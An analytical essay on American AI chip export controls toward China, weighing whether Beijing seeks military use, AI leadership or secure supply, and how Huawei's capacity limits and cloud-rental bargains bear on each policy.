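If Chinese planners mainly want chips for direct military use, the obvious policy is to target named users, such as weapons laboratories, PLA units and their suppliers. The record so far suggests that such controls make buying harder but do not stop it, since named users can buy from resellers and from suppliers not on any American list.

Denying chips to China as a whole would not solve this problem either, because the PLA's known requests probably add up to only a few thousand chips. If a million restricted chips have reached China, stopping 99 percent of them would still have let in 10,000. The PLA could also use Huawei's chips or rent computing power from a Chinese data centre. Washington can make direct military use harder and perhaps prevent very large military clusters, but it cannot realistically stop a Chinese military headquarters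 from running a language model.

If planners want a general lead in AI, broad denial makes more sense, because building the most capable models takes many chips. It still works only if AI leadership continues to depend on compute, enforcement is good enough to produce something like Rhodium's larger gaps, and the United States can turn a lead of a year or two into a lasting advantage. The last condition is the hardest to judge. An extra year could be decisive if AI soon begins to improve itself rapidly. If progress is more gradual, the effect would mostly be that China, including the PLA, gets similar systems a little later.

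China's motives affect how urgent this policy is more than whether it makes sense. Slowing Chinese laboratories has some military value even if Beijing is not racing, because the PLA can download their models. But without a race, the United States has more time and less reason to accept the drawbacks of strict denial, including the risk of persuading Beijing to start one.

Some of that harm falls on other countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) identified several assumptions behind American AI policy, including that the United States could make the rest of the world dependent on its technology and set conditions for access to compute. Those conditions have now changed suddenly for Malaysia and Brazil. Their governments may begin to value secure supply for much the same reasons that China's does.

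If planners mainly want secure supply, critics expect further controls to speed up Chinese self-reliance. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* lists this among the main objections to broad restrictions, along with the harm to American companies. The worry is plausible, since companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad will need more of Huawei's.

More demand would not necessarily lead to more chips, however, because Huawei already has more potential customers than it can supply. SMIC's capacity and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory limit its output. Extra demand could help Chinese engineers improve Huawei's software, because more of them would have to use it, but it would do less to solve the manufacturing problems, at least before 2030.

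Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the objection. Suppose Chinese chip production grew quickly only because of strict enforcement, and would have grown slowly under a bargain. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold in either case. Strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead for a few years but no advantage by the end of the decade, and after that China's stronger industry could leave the United States worse off than a bargain would have. If strict enforcement had a smaller effect on Chinese production, the United States would still have a larger lead in 2030 than under a bargain.

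The choice therefore depends on how soon AI advances. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying that China will win in the long term because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term". Someone who expects a decisive advance in AI by 2028 has less reason to fear a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2032 than someone who expects slow progress.

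ICLE also notes that some critics of chip controls want tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. Selling chips while restricting the equipment makes sense against a rival that cares most about secure supply, because the sales take some customers from Huawei and the restrictions directly slow its factories. But Beijing would see the purpose of such a policy at once and could refuse the chips, as it mostly did with the H20.

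A bargain like the one Rhodium describes faces the same difficulty. Chinese companies would rent from American cloud providers, which could monitor them and cut them off overnight. A planner who wanted compute above all might accept those terms, but one who wanted secure supply would object that they involve almost everything China had been trying to escape since 2013.
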